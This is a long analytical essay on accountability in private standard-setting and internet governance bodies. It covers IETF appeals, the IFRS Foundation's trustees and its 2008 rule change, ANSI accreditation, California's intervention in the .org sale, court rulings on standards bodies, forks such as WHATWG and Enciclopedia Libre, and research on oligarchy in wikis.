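Robert Elz won an appeal against the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) in 2003 because he could point to a written requirement. In 2002 the IESG had decided to promote a draft specification for IPv6 internet addresses to Draft Standard, then the second of three grades. The specification required the last 64 of an address's 128 bits to identify a device's connection to its network in nearly all ordinary addresses. The rules of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) required every feature of a Draft Standard to have at least two independent implementations that worked together.

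Elz objected that no software enforced the 64-bit rule. Operators were using other lengths, so a program that followed the text strictly would not work with the others. The IESG rejected his appeal, saying that it tested whether software worked together when configured correctly, and that nobody had to prove that software blocked incorrect settings.

Elz appealed to the IAB on 4 January 2003 and received a ruling six weeks later. The IAB (2003) agreed with the IESG about testing and thought the 64-bit boundary should stay. But it found that the draft did not make clear which parts were requirements, that this broke the IETF's rules, and that the IESG had ignored the problem in its reply. It barred publication as a Draft Standard but allowed it at the lower grade of Proposed Standard. It also found that the draft conflicted with two existing specifications and recommended correcting those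 specifications. In April, Wasserman (2003) reported that the working group had agreed to update its document.

This was a narrow reversal. In 2006 the IETF published a new version as a Draft Standard, which was clearer for implementers but kept the 64-bit rule Elz had argued against.

### An appeal that failed

The hardest recent dispute concerns encryption that can resist quantum computers. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, lets two computers agree on a secret key, but a large quantum computer could break the methods traditionally used for this. The replacement is ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST selected in a public competition. A hybrid combines ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker has to break both. The disputed draft specifies ML-KEM alone. Its supporters argue that this is simpler, and want it for buyers whose security rules prescribe it. Its opponents see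 no reason to drop the older method, which adds protection with little overhead. One of them, Bernstein, designed the older method in the usual hybrid.

On 15 April 2025 the chairs of the TLS working group declared rough consensus to adopt the draft as a group project. Of the 30 participants in the call, 23 were in favour, 6 were against and 1 was ambivalent. Bernstein complained the same day. In June the responsible Area Director, Paul Wouters, refused to process Bernstein's formal complaint because it rejected the terms under which the IETF may copy and modify contributions.

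Bernstein appealed to the IESG in August and lost on 1 October. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG upheld Wouters's refusal, declined to consider whether there had been consensus, and said Bernstein could file again with the Area Directors in the proper form. He went back to the IESG two weeks later. The IESG (2025) then ignored the offending text and asked the responsible Area Director to decide the unanswered question of whether the chairs had called consensus correctly. That was Wouters, whose handling of the dispute was part of Bernstein's complaint, and he agreed with the chairs. It had taken more than six months to get a ruling on the substance. On the five-outcome scale, this is a reopening with the same result.

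In December the IAB (2025) found no process violation in the private discussion of appeals, citing longstanding practice, and in January the IAB (2026) declined to act on further complaints. Bernstein then appealed again on the consensus question, asking on his own site, cr.yp.to (2026), for a public correction of the chairs' claim. The appeal brought only limited exposure. The IAB denied it on 30 June 2026 but observed that the Area Director's first description of the adoption call did not accurately reflect the record. When participants began quoting this, the IAB clarified that its remark concerned accuracy, not bad faith, and that it had not overturned anything (Wouters (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*).

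Ordinary objections in the working group accomplished more. Adoption only starts work on a draft, and publishing it requires a second finding of consensus. The chairs sought that consensus in late 2025 but had to concede that they did not have it, which Bernstein (2026) attributes to the security objections. After two more rounds, they declared rough consensus on 19 July 2026, putting support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, co-chair Joseph Salowey replied that they would not release further analysis. The draft had improved by then. Its registry entry does not recommend pure ML-KEM, and the chairs had agreed to explain in the text that this means the IETF has made no statement about its suitability.

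The consultant Marin Ivezic, who traces these steps in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026), thinks the group reached a defensible answer but blames the chairs for publishing a fraction without explaining it. That seems right. Rough consensus doesn't require a head count, but an appeal body can only review a judgement if the person who made it gives reasons. Elz could show the IAB a sentence in the rulebook and a missing implementation, whereas Bernstein had to show that the chairs had misjudged a discussion that the IETF's rules let them judge.

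### Should appeals be harder to file?

IETF leaders have responded to the many complaints by tightening the rules for filing them. Since October 2025 the IESG has ignored instructions in appeals about how it must process them. In February 2026 the IAB (2026) published its own requirements, including that an appellant must identify a specific IESG decision. These changes are modest, and Lars Eggert, a former IETF chair, wants to go further. *Requiring Support for Appealing to the IESG and IAB* (2025, revised July 2026) proposes that people must gain others' support before they can appeal.

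Requiring appellants to find supporters would reduce the work for volunteers, who have to answer every appeal. One man has filed most of the recent ones. But a similar requirement at ICANN ended both of the At-Large committee's petitions before anyone held a public forum on them. Elz filed his appeal alone. He might have found supporters, but the engineers best placed to help him were in the working group he was challenging. Limiting how often one person can bring the same dispute would reduce repeated appeals without shutting out a lone critic who is right.

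The IAB had told Bernstein that if he disliked private discussion of appeals, he should propose a different policy. He commented on a rewrite of the standards process, and the editors temporarily removed the text about non-public discussion. In July 2026 the working group in charge decided to restore it, according to its minutes (IETF 2026), after a review concluded that the existing rules had never required every discussion to be public.

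### Experts, trustees and public authorities

The IFRS Foundation's accounting standards come from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a small group of paid experts, and a sister board writes its standards on sustainability reporting. The foundation's trustees appoint the members of both boards, raise the money and check that the boards follow due process. Due process for accounting standards requires the IASB to publish a draft, invite comments, normally for 120 days, discuss them in public meetings and approve the final text by a supermajority. The IASB also publishes its reasons, along with any dissents. A company or investor who thinks the board skipped a step can complain to the trustees' due process committee, but no outside panel hears the case.

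The Monitoring Board, a group of securities regulators and other public authorities that the foundation added in 2009, oversees the trustees. It approves their appointment, reviews their work and can refer an accounting problem to them, but it cannot write or veto a standard. In August 2026 the IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board (2026) approved the trustees' choice of Steven Maijoor, a former head of the EU's securities regulator, as their chair. The IFRS Foundation (2026) announced him together with Sam Woods, a former British bank regulator who now chairs the IASB. The regulators therefore oversee people much like themselves, which probably helps with trust and competence but makes them less likely to ask questions only an outsider would think of.

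### The rule change of October 2008

In the worst weeks of the banking crisis, the IASB changed an accounting rule within days and without consulting the public. The old rule required banks to value the assets they held for trading at market prices, which were collapsing. American rules allowed banks to move assets out of this category in rare circumstances, and European banks and governments wanted the same freedom. The European Commission threatened to rewrite the rule for EU companies if the board did not act. The trustees agreed to suspend due process, and on 13 October 2008 the board allowed banks to move the assets and to backdate the change to 1 July, before the steepest falls. Deutsche Bank avoided more than €800 million of write-downs that quarter and reported a small profit. David Tweedie, the board's chairman at the time, later told British MPs that he had considered resigning.

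The existing rule was reversed under outside pressure. The internal safeguard had no effect because the trustees who were supposed to enforce due process waived it. They argue that this was better than letting the Commission write its own version, which would have split the world's largest user of the standards from everyone else and could have led the next government with troubled banks to do the same. Even so, nobody consulted investors, who lost information about the banks' losses when they most needed it.

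The trustees who oversee the International Accounting Standards Board tightened the rules on public consultation after the board skipped it in 2008. Under the board's due process handbook, three-quarters of the trustees must now agree to a comment period of less than 30 days, and the board can never skip consultation altogether. When it wanted to simplify the accounting for rent reductions during the pandemic in 2020, it still asked for comments, for 14 days. The board was under less pressure than in 2008, since no government was threatening to stop using its standards.

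The trustees had proposed the Monitoring Board earlier in 2008, so it was not a reaction to the events of October. It is also unlikely to prevent a repeat, because the European Commission, which applied the pressure, is a member and now helps to supervise the people who gave in to it. The Council of the EU notes the Commission's membership in its account of the foundation's governance.

### Pressure over money and recognition

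Governments now put pressure on the foundation mainly through its budget. It cannot tax the countries that use its standards, so it depends heavily on what they agree to contribute. Its income fell from £68 million in 2024 to £66 million in 2025, and it turned a loss into a £1.7 million surplus only by cutting costs (Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026)). In March 2026 Erkki Liikanen, then chair of the trustees, told the European Parliament that the EU's contribution had not kept pace with inflation (Bloomberg Tax's *EU Urged to Boost Funding for Global Accounting Standard-Setter* (2026)).

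American pressure has been more pointed. In September 2025 Paul Atkins, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which also has a seat on the Monitoring Board, warned that the agency might reconsider a 2007 decision that lets foreign companies use IFRS accounts in the United States without reconciling them to American rules. He wanted the IFRS Foundation to secure stable funding for its accounting board and to put that board ahead of sustainability work. In August 2026 the IFRS Foundation (2026) announced a five-year plan that assesses the needs of its two boards separately. This fits the American demand, but the foundation was short of money and had its own reasons to do it. So far the pressure counts as exposure, because the visible results are costs and cuts, and no standard has been withdrawn.

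In 2025 the IFRS Foundation's trustees decided to cut both of its boards from 14 members to 10 (IFRS Foundation (2025)). Only afterwards did they ask the public about the matching changes to the constitution, with comments due by 16 November 2026. They took the decision first although they require the boards to consult before making even minor changes to their standards.

### Accreditation

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), itself a private nonprofit, accredits more than 200 American standard-setters and oversees their procedures. They must open their committees to anyone materially affected, prevent any one interest from dominating, respond to objections and hear appeals. Someone who has exhausted a standard-setter's own appeals can take the case to ANSI, which also audits standard-setters and can suspend or withdraw their accreditation. A standard-setter that loses accreditation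 can keep publishing, but cannot call its documents American National Standards, a label that regulators and public buyers look for.

ANSI accreditation corrects the weakness in the IFRS trustees' position in 2008, because the body that certifies the procedure is separate from the one that might want to waive it. The IETF works without accreditation, and an outside referee would have helped Bernstein, if only by giving him an earlier answer from someone other than the Area Director. But ANSI reviews how a developer reached a decision, not whether the standard is good. Withdrawing accreditation would also hurt everyone who relies on the developer's other standards, so ANSI has good reason to settle for a corrected procedure.

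### Who wins when everyone follows the rules

*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, uses surveys of companies in the United States and Europe to study who influences private standard-setting. It finds that money and technical skill matter but do not determine the outcome. Companies do best when their domestic institutions fit the international body, because they hear about proposals early and can present a common position while the text is still easy to change. In accounting this favoured the Americans, who had a single strong standard-setter that resembled the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). In product standards it favoured the Europeans, whose national bodies fed directly into the international organisations, while hundreds of American developers competed with one another.

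This account explains why Europe threatened the accounting board from outside in 2008, because its banks and governments had less influence inside the board than the size of their markets would suggest. The account also explains why appeals do so little for outsiders. A company that shapes a draft in its first month breaks no rule, so outsiders have nothing to appeal against.

The IETF has no national delegations, so the advantage there goes to whoever can pay someone to follow a mailing list for years. In a 2025 survey of its community, industry made up 53% of participants, academia 22%, civil society 9% and government 8%, according to slides from the July 2026 meeting (IETF (2026)). Open participation does help determined critics, as Elz and the opponents of pure ML-KEM showed, but they were all experts. People who only use the internet, or whose pensions depend on a company's accounts,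 have to rely on an expert who shares their interests.

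## When did governments, courts or the threat of leaving do what internal rules could not?

Outside pressure has sometimes achieved what private bodies' internal rules could not. In 2020 California's attorney general helped stop the sale of the .org registry. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held an engineering society liable for its volunteers' abuse of a safety code. In 2004 a group of browser makers broke away from the consortium that wrote the standard for web pages, and fifteen years later the consortium gave them responsibility for it. But public officials rarely have time for such cases, courts need a plaintiff with a right to sue, and most people who depend on a global body have no alternative to it.

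### Who can take a charity to court

A state attorney general's supervision of charities grew out of the English Crown's enforcement of charitable trusts. California's Government Code section 12598, which covers ICANN, gives the attorney general primary responsibility for making charities follow their articles of incorporation and for protecting their assets.

An attorney general's investigation of a charity usually starts with a letter asking for records. At a 2017 seminar, a California deputy attorney general described the steps that can follow, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Updates from the California Attorney General on Charity Regulation and Enforcement*. The office can issue a subpoena, list violations for the charity to correct, or have the charity file a promise with a court that it will comply. It can also impose penalties, cancel the charity's registration, sue, or bring criminal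 charges. A court can remove a director for fraud or gross abuse of authority and bar them from returning. It can also make individual defendants, including directors, pay the state's legal costs. In most states the attorney general can seek to dissolve a nonprofit, or can settle on condition that it accepts monitoring, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Charities Regulation 101*.

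Few others can sue. California's *Corporations Code section 5142* limits suits over a breach of charitable trust to the corporation, its members, officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, the attorney general, and anyone the attorney general authorises. ICANN has no members, so internet users are not on the list, and neither are small donors to a charity. Under the common law, donors can enforce the terms of a gift only if they reserved that right when they made it. A very large donor may find another way into court, as Elon Musk did against OpenAI, but a jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

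These limits protect charities from harassment, since a charity with a million donors could otherwise face a million plaintiffs. But wrongdoing goes unpunished when the attorney general is busy. In *Amicus Curiae Brief of the California Attorney General*, Bonta, Ibanez and colleagues (2022) told the state's supreme court that the office could not reasonably investigate all alleged wrongdoing by more than 100,000 charities, and that authorising other people to sue also takes up a lot of its time.

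In *Turner v. Victoria*, Debra Turner, a director of a California foundation, sued four fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's son. The four re-elected one another and left her off the board, and the lower courts dismissed her claims because she was no longer a director. In August 2023 Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court of California that Turner could continue her suit. Otherwise, directors accused of wrongdoing could end a lawsuit by ousting the person who brought it. The court had already let dissenting trustees sue in 1964, in a dispute over changes at a medical college that the attorney general had judged harmless.

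A dissenting director is therefore the most useful private enforcer a California charity can have, but the director has to file suit while still in office. The ruling would not help someone whose colleagues remove them first, as James Heilman's did at the Wikimedia Foundation, even if Florida, where the foundation is incorporated, had the same rule.

US states have few staff to oversee charities. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, counted about 355 lawyers and other staff doing this work in 48 US jurisdictions, using data from 2013 and 2014. Nearly a third of the jurisdictions had less than one full-time post. The researchers also interviewed 39 offices about their most common enforcement work, and 62% named fundraising abuses while 36% named governance. A later Urban Institute brief found that staffing was related to how much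 enforcement an office did.

California has more staff than most states, with over 50 people in its charity registry alone in 2017, but much of their work is paperwork. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General's Supervision of Charities, Charitable Trusts, and Professional Fundraisers* counts 109,287 registered charities and 78,175 notices about late filings over two years. An office like this cannot follow ICANN's work from week to week. It will notice a dispute only when people complain loudly enough, as many did in the winter of 2019.

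### The sale of .org

In 2002 ICANN held a competition for the right to run .org, the domain ending that most nonprofits use. The Internet Society won and created a nonprofit, Public Interest Registry (PIR), to operate it. By 2018 PIR was taking in almost $95 million a year and passing more than $48 million of it to the society.

On 13 November 2019, a few months after ICANN removed the price caps on .org, the Internet Society announced that it would sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.13 billion, according to CircleID's *Dot org sale delayed after California's attorney general letter* (2020). PIR would become a for-profit company with a $360 million loan to repay. The society would receive an endowment of about $1 billion, so it would no longer depend on a single business.

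The society's trustees had decided this without public debate. ICANN had a say only because its contract with PIR required ICANN's written consent to a change of control, and ICANN could not unreasonably withhold that consent. Clarivate, which then owned the domain management business MarkMonitor, noted that ICANN routinely approves such requests.

The first letter of protest reached ICANN two days after the announcement, and more than 30 had arrived by April. The critics included members of the US Congress, UN human rights experts, an association of state charity officials, ICANN's own At-Large committee and an advisory body of the Internet Society. A joint letter was signed by 824 nonprofits, including the Girl Scouts. The critics worried about higher prices, censorship and what a profit-seeking owner might do with users' data. Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of PIR, called the deal's secrecy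 "a failure of process", according to EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020).

Ethos and PIR offered to write some promises into the contract with ICANN. They would limit price rises until June 2027 and set up a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to the policies on free expression and user data. They also promised a fund for .org users, but did not fix its size. ICANN asked PIR for more information three times, and ICANN and PIR kept extending the deadline for an answer.

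In January, the office of California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, asked ICANN for information. ICANN (2020) announced the request and acknowledged that the office regulated it. In a later resolution, the board called the request a subpoena. On 15 April, two days before the board was due to decide, Becerra (2020) wrote in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval".

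Becerra based this on ICANN's articles of incorporation, which commit it to the global public interest in a stable internet. He pointed out that PIR would have to pay taxes as well as service a loan due in five years, and that Ethos had not said which new services would bring in the money. If the plan failed, the registry, whose users included the Red Cross and the World Health Organization, might have to cut its operations. He promised to take whatever action was necessary to protect nonprofits. ICANN took the item off its agenda and agreed with PIR on a fifth extension, until 4 May. On 30 April the board refused consent.

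### How much did the letter matter?

ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) describes the letter as one reason to refuse, but not decisive by itself. The directors' other reasons were good. The loan would benefit the seller and the investors but not .org. Ethos had never run a registry, and PIR would not disclose exactly how much each investor owned. PIR's own board would approve the members of the Stewardship Council, which made the council's independence doubtful. ICANN would also have to enforce the new owner's promises, a job it did not want. Its staff had been asking about many of these matters since December, before the directors heard from Becerra.

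The timing still suggests that the letter had an effect. Domain Name Wire's *ICANN's attorney general problem* (2020) describes the board as ready to decide until Becerra wrote, and says that he, unlike other opponents, had "teeth". Gizmodo's *Sale of .ORG Registry to Private Equity Vampires Stalled* repeats a report from The Register, whose sources thought the letter had unnerved ICANN into postponing the vote. Neither article shows how the directors would have voted on 17 April.

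ICANN's removal of the price caps in 2019 offers a rough comparison. It went ahead although, by Becerra's count, only six commenters were in favour. In 2020 it faced similar public anger over the sale, but also an official who could take it to court, and it refused to approve the sale. The two decisions differed in other ways too. A sale is harder to undo than a change to a contract, and the pandemic had made a heavily indebted registry look riskier. Still, public comment alone had a poor record of changing this board's decisions.

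The letter also helped protect ICANN from PIR, which could have sued over an unreasonable refusal. To support its decision, the board cited Becerra's continuing investigation and noted that authorities in Pennsylvania, where PIR was incorporated, had not yet approved PIR's conversion into a company. Ethos complained of a "dangerous precedent" and said it was considering its options (Murphy 2020, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*), but the sale went no further.

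This counts as a reversal of the Internet Society's decision to sell. Associations Now's *ICANN Rejects Sale of .Org Domain to Private Equity Firm* (2020) credits associations, nonprofits and the attorney general together. That seems fair, since Becerra cited the objectors at length and might not have acted without them. But the clause requiring ICANN's consent mattered most. Becerra supervised ICANN, but the seller and PIR were not California corporations, so his influence over the sale depended on ICANN's power to refuse it. ICANN's own accountability mechanisms contributed much less. The At-Large committee gave advice and the board held a public forum, but the Empowered Community has no vote on whether a registry changes owner.

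### Can one state speak for the internet?

Becerra wrote that the global internet community, "of which innumerable Californians are a part", would be better off without the sale. He may have been right, but only Californians had elected him. He quoted the passage in ICANN's articles that describes the internet as owned by no single nation, but he did so in a letter setting out what one American state required of ICANN. ICANN's bylaws require it to take governments' advice into account while avoiding capture, and a board that obeys whichever official has the power to sue it does not meet that requirement.

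Government pressure has also pushed ICANN toward a worse decision. In August 2005 an official at the US Commerce Department, which then supervised ICANN under contract, asked it to delay approving .xxx after conservative groups campaigned against the domain. Other governments objected too, and ICANN's board eventually rejected the application, a decision that arbitrators later faulted. The accounting board's rushed rule change in 2008 was a similar case.

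An attorney general's intervention is easier to defend, because the office enforces purposes the organisation chose for itself and must persuade a judge before it can compel anything. Becerra wrote "must", but only a court could have made ICANN comply. He probably overstated his legal argument, since the articles leave the board to judge what the public interest requires, but no court tested it because ICANN refused the sale. This did little damage, as the board had good reasons of its own to refuse. But a different attorney general might write just as firmly in support of a buyer, and directors who want to avoid a lawsuit would feel the same pressure to agree. This matters more now that attorneys general have used the same supervisory powers to obtain commitments from OpenAI.

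### Two rulings on standards bodies

Courts decide far fewer of these disputes than attorneys general could in theory bring, but court rulings last longer. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court dealt with insiders who had used a standard against a competitor. The society (ASME) writes a boiler safety code that most American states had made law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel sold a rival device with a time delay and won over an important customer in 1971.

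A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chair of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chair helped draft McDonnell & Miller's letter asking ASME whether a time delay was acceptable. The chair prepared the reply, which went out on ASME's stationery and implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used this reply to discourage customers from buying from Hydrolevel. ASME issued a clarification after Hydrolevel complained, but it did not repair the damage, and Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law in 1975.

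The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, even though ASME had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, because the two men had acted with its apparent authority. The majority reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse and would do so if it had to pay. The dissenters thought it unfair to impose triple damages on a nonprofit for a plot that did not benefit it, and feared that the risk would discourage people from writing voluntary standards. In 2004 Congress partly addressed these objections by limiting the liability of standard-setters that notify the government of their activities to actual damages.

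On the five-outcome scale, the case counts as exposure because the money came too late to win back Hydrolevel's customers. But it achieved more than most such cases. ASME began requiring more people to review each interpretation and publishing the results, and every other American standard-setter learned that its volunteers' conflicts of interest could cost it money. The ruling did nothing for people who simply think a standard is bad, because Hydrolevel won by showing that insiders had rigged the process and that it had lost sales as a result.

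In the EU, the dispute was about who could read the standards. Private bodies write "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request, and products that follow them are presumed to comply with EU safety law. National standards institutes then sell the texts. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, a California nonprofit that puts laws and standards online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

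The Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal on 5 March 2024. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in people being able to read them, but it did not decide whether copyright protects the texts. The European standards body CEN and several national institutes had supported the Commission in court. Under the EU's law on access to documents, the two groups had to prove only that the Commission had turned them down, not that they had suffered any loss. That made the case much easier to bring than Hydrolevel's, but it also meant that the court could rule only on access, not on what the standards required.

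### When insiders have to worry about people leaving

Both rulings concerned standards that governments had written into law or given legal force. When a standard is truly voluntary, people who dislike it can ignore it and can sometimes replace the body that wrote it.

In 2004 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which wrote the HTML standard for web pages, wanted to replace it with a stricter standard that was incompatible with much of the existing web. Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up their own group to extend HTML instead. Because they made the browsers, they could make sure their version worked. W3C adopted their draft as its starting point in 2007, abandoned its own successor in 2009, and agreed in 2019 to leave the standard to them. The three companies reversed W3C's decision by working outside it rather than through a formal appeal. This also moved control from a consortium with hundreds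 of members to a few browser makers, and it is not clear that people who use the web benefited.

Wikipedia's best-known fork happened in February 2002, when the site still belonged to Bomis, Jimmy Wales's company. Larry Sanger, who was paid to run the project, mentioned that Bomis might sell advertising on the site. Most of the active Spanish editors, led by Edgar Enyedy, copied the articles to a server at the University of Seville and continued there as Enciclopedia Libre. That summer Wikipedia moved from a .com to a .org address, and in 2003 Wales created the Wikimedia Foundation. The site has never carried advertising.

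Enyedy later claimed much of the credit for keeping advertising off Wikipedia. The fork is best classed as deterrence, because Bomis publicly raised the idea of advertising and dropped it after editors left. But many English-speaking editors also hated the idea, and the online advertising market had just collapsed, so the fork was probably one cause among several. The fork helped Wikipedia more than it helped Enciclopedia Libre, which stayed ahead of the Spanish Wikipedia for a couple of years and then fell behind.

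A fork is much harder now. The articles are as easy to copy as ever, but nobody can copy Wikipedia's name, its place in search results or the habits of its readers. The fork that worked best had help with all three. In 2012 volunteers at Wikitravel, a travel guide owned by Internet Brands, moved to a copy called Wikivoyage, which the Wikimedia Foundation agreed to host. Internet Brands sued two of the volunteers, including Heilman, and later dropped the case. Like the Wikitravel volunteers, a group leaving Wikipedia today would have a licence to copy the text, but it would not have a well-known charity waiting to host it.

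Some of ICANN's jobs are easier to take away than others. Under a memorandum from 2000, the IETF can cancel ICANN's work on protocol numbers with six months' notice. The threat is credible because the records are public and a new operator would mainly have to keep lists. The engineers who use the records already take part in the IETF and could agree on where to look.

The root zone is a harder case. The designers of the 2016 transition wrote a separation process into ICANN's bylaws to replace the threat in the old US contract. A review team must first recommend a special working group. The councils for country-code and generic names must each support this by a supermajority, and the board must approve it. If the group then recommends moving the work, the proposal needs another round of approvals, including the board's, so the people who might lose the work have a say in whether it moves.

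No one has taken the first step in the separation process. The latest five-yearly review of the root-zone work produced four recommendations, which the board approved in September 2025, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*. Planners gave all four top priority in early 2026. The possibility of separation may encourage this sort of diligence, but there is no evidence that ICANN has changed a decision because of it, so it counts as having had no effect so far.

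Even without those hurdles, leaving would be hard, because the root is useful only if everybody uses the same one. People have run alternative roots since the 1990s, but hardly anyone can reach the addresses in them. An insider has reason to worry about exit when the people who might leave can take what they need with them, can act together and have somewhere to go. Browser makers met all three conditions, but the nonprofits on .org did not. A charity that moved to another domain ending would have had to change its email addresses and would have lost the links that bring people to its site, so it would probably have paid Ethos's higher prices instead.

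## Which devices changed what insiders did?

Insiders gave way most clearly when someone they did not control could withhold or damage something they needed. California's attorney general could take ICANN to court, browser makers could ship their own version of HTML, and Wikipedia's administrators could stop clearing up vandalism. Complainants usually won less through formal procedures, though both patterns have exceptions.

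### Seven devices compared

The outcomes listed here are the best that anyone has obtained with each device, and the usual result is worse.

| Device | Times used | Best outcome | Time taken | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review (ICANN) | At least 24 claims | Reversal (.xxx) | 11 to 34 months to a ruling | Anyone directly harmed who can pay |
| Community veto (ICANN) | No rejection vote; two petitions that failed early | Deterrence (2024 appeals amendment) | About three months | ICANN's constituencies, acting together |
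| Election (Wikimedia) | Once to undo a removal | Reversal (Heilman) | 17 months | Editors, from a list the board can cut |
| Internal appeal | 58 to the IESG, at least 28 to the IAB, dozens at ICANN | Reversal (IPv6 addresses, Fram) | Six weeks to over six months | Anyone at the IETF; people materially harmed at ICANN |
| Periodic review (ICANN) | Three accountability reviews, two of the root-zone work | Exposure | About a year, then years to carry out | Volunteers from the constituencies |
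| State supervision, including courts | At least seven episodes | Reversal (.org) | Days (2008 accounting rule) to seven years (boiler code) | Officials, and plaintiffs with standing |
| Exit | Three departures | Reversal (HTML) | Months (Spanish Wikipedia) to 15 years (HTML) | People who can take what they need with them |

Only independent review has a record complete enough to calculate a success rate. ICANNWiki, a reference site about ICANN, lists 22 proceedings filed between 2008 and 2021, and Altanovo and Namecheap have each filed another since. Panels ruled in 15 of the 22 and found for the claimant, at least in part, in ten. Five ended without a ruling, one of them because the claimant did not pay its share of the costs, and the list shows two as open. A typical ruling took about 20 months. According to Murphy, the long absence of a standing panel delayed many cases.

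Panels ruled against Booking.com over .hotels and against Vistaprint over .webs, but made ICANN pay part of the costs in both cases. The Booking.com panel also wanted ICANN to review how it handles confusingly similar domain endings before the next round of applications. The Vistaprint panel asked the board to consider a further review of the expert decision against the company.

Internal appeals fail far more often, partly because they are free and attract weaker complaints. But they are the only formal device that has let one engineer, acting alone, reverse a decision.

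The community veto worked best when the board needed consent, and the board will soon need it again. On 22 October 2026 the board adopted rules for country domain endings in other scripts, according to Domain Brief's *ICANN beschließt Regeln für internationalisierte Länderendungen und lehnt eine Prüfstufe ab*. Disputes over these endings are to stay outside independent review and reconsideration. That requires a bylaw change, and the board described the Empowered Community's answer as open. Consent seems likely, because the country-code managers wrote the rules and have their own review procedure.

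Insiders can tamper with both elections and periodic reviews. Wikimedia's trustees shortened the 2025 ballot, ICANN replaced its user elections with a committee, and ICANN's board postponed the review meant to examine it.

### Answering to rules or to powerful users

A reversal can also make things worse, as the 2008 accounting change did for investors. Koppell's later book, *World Rule* (2010), helps to explain why. It compares 25 organisations that make rules across borders, from the World Trade Organization to the Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that sets forestry standards. Koppell examined how each represents its members, makes rules, secures compliance and admits interest groups. He then used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar cases, to see which designs go with which kinds of membership, funding and subject.

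Koppell sorted the organisations into three models, which he called classical, cartel and symbiotic. He concluded that all of them have to trade responsibility (keeping to their mandate and norms) against responsiveness (satisfying the constituents whose support they need). Good design can soften the conflict but not remove it. In a largely favourable review, *Legitimacy dilemmas in global governance*, Fogarty noted that the book relies more on earlier scholarship than on new evidence. Fogarty also found it unclear which organisations the conclusions cover, since the book leaves out the IMF, the World Bank and the European Union.

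The distinction between responsibility and responsiveness is useful even if the statistics are largely inconclusive. Arbitrators and appeal boards ask whether insiders followed their own rules, so they enforce responsibility. Exit and government pressure enforce responsiveness, and they can work even when no one has broken a rule. The browser makers simply disagreed with W3C about how HTML should develop, and the European Commission pushed the accounting board into skipping its own procedure.

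### Do leaders entrench themselves if nothing stops them?

Devices matter more if leaders drift away from their members, as the sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1915 that they do. His "iron law of oligarchy" holds that as a voluntary organisation grows, a few leaders monopolise authority and begin to pursue their own interests. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill tested this on 683 wikis. None was Wikipedia; all were hosted by Wikia, a company Jimmy Wales co-founded to host wikis on subjects such as video games and television series. Shaw and Hill ranked 76,473 wikis by number of contributors, kept the top 1%, dropped those with corrupted data, and followed the rest week by week until April 2010.

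As a wiki gained contributors, it became less likely to appoint new administrators. Administrators also made more of the edits to policy pages and undid more of the edits by experienced users, which Shaw and Hill took as a sign that leaders' interests had diverged from members'. The result for appointments is modest, as their estimate implies that a wiki with twice as many contributors had about 14% lower odds of adding an administrator in a given week.

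The other two effects are tiny. Shaw and Hill's coefficients of 0.025 and 0.045 imply that 1% more contributors goes with about 0.03% more policy edits by administrators and 0.05% more undone edits. They report these rises as 3% and 5%, which is too high because both sides of their equation are logarithms. They acknowledge that for a typical wiki the change is a fraction of an edit per week.

Konieczny's *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009) had reached a more hopeful conclusion. It traced how Wikipedia's policy on verifiable sources developed and found many factors that prevent or slow oligarchy. Both findings could be right, since Konieczny studied a single policy closely, while Shaw and Hill averaged over hundreds of smaller sites. Shaw and Hill's tests also do not track individuals, so they cannot establish that the founders themselves stayed in charge.

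The study gives a reason not to rely on exit alone. Although anyone could copy a Wikia wiki's text under its free licence, its leaders still became slightly more entrenched as the wiki grew. Some research on voluntary associations predicts such entrenchment, because members who can easily leave have less reason to stay and challenge their leaders.

### Where accountability devices come from

Lall's *Making Global Governance Accountable* traces the spread of formal accountability devices among 52 international institutions, mostly intergovernmental ones such as the World Bank and UN agencies. It scores each institution for every year from 1960 to 2018 on five kinds of device: access to information, evaluation, complaints procedures, investigation of staff misconduct, and participation by outsiders. Institutions were more likely to strengthen these devices when more international nongovernmental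 organisations, such as campaigning groups, worked in their field. Groups based in an institution's five largest member economies accounted for about half of this relationship. The relationship was stronger where governments found the institution's work hard to monitor, as with aid projects in remote places.

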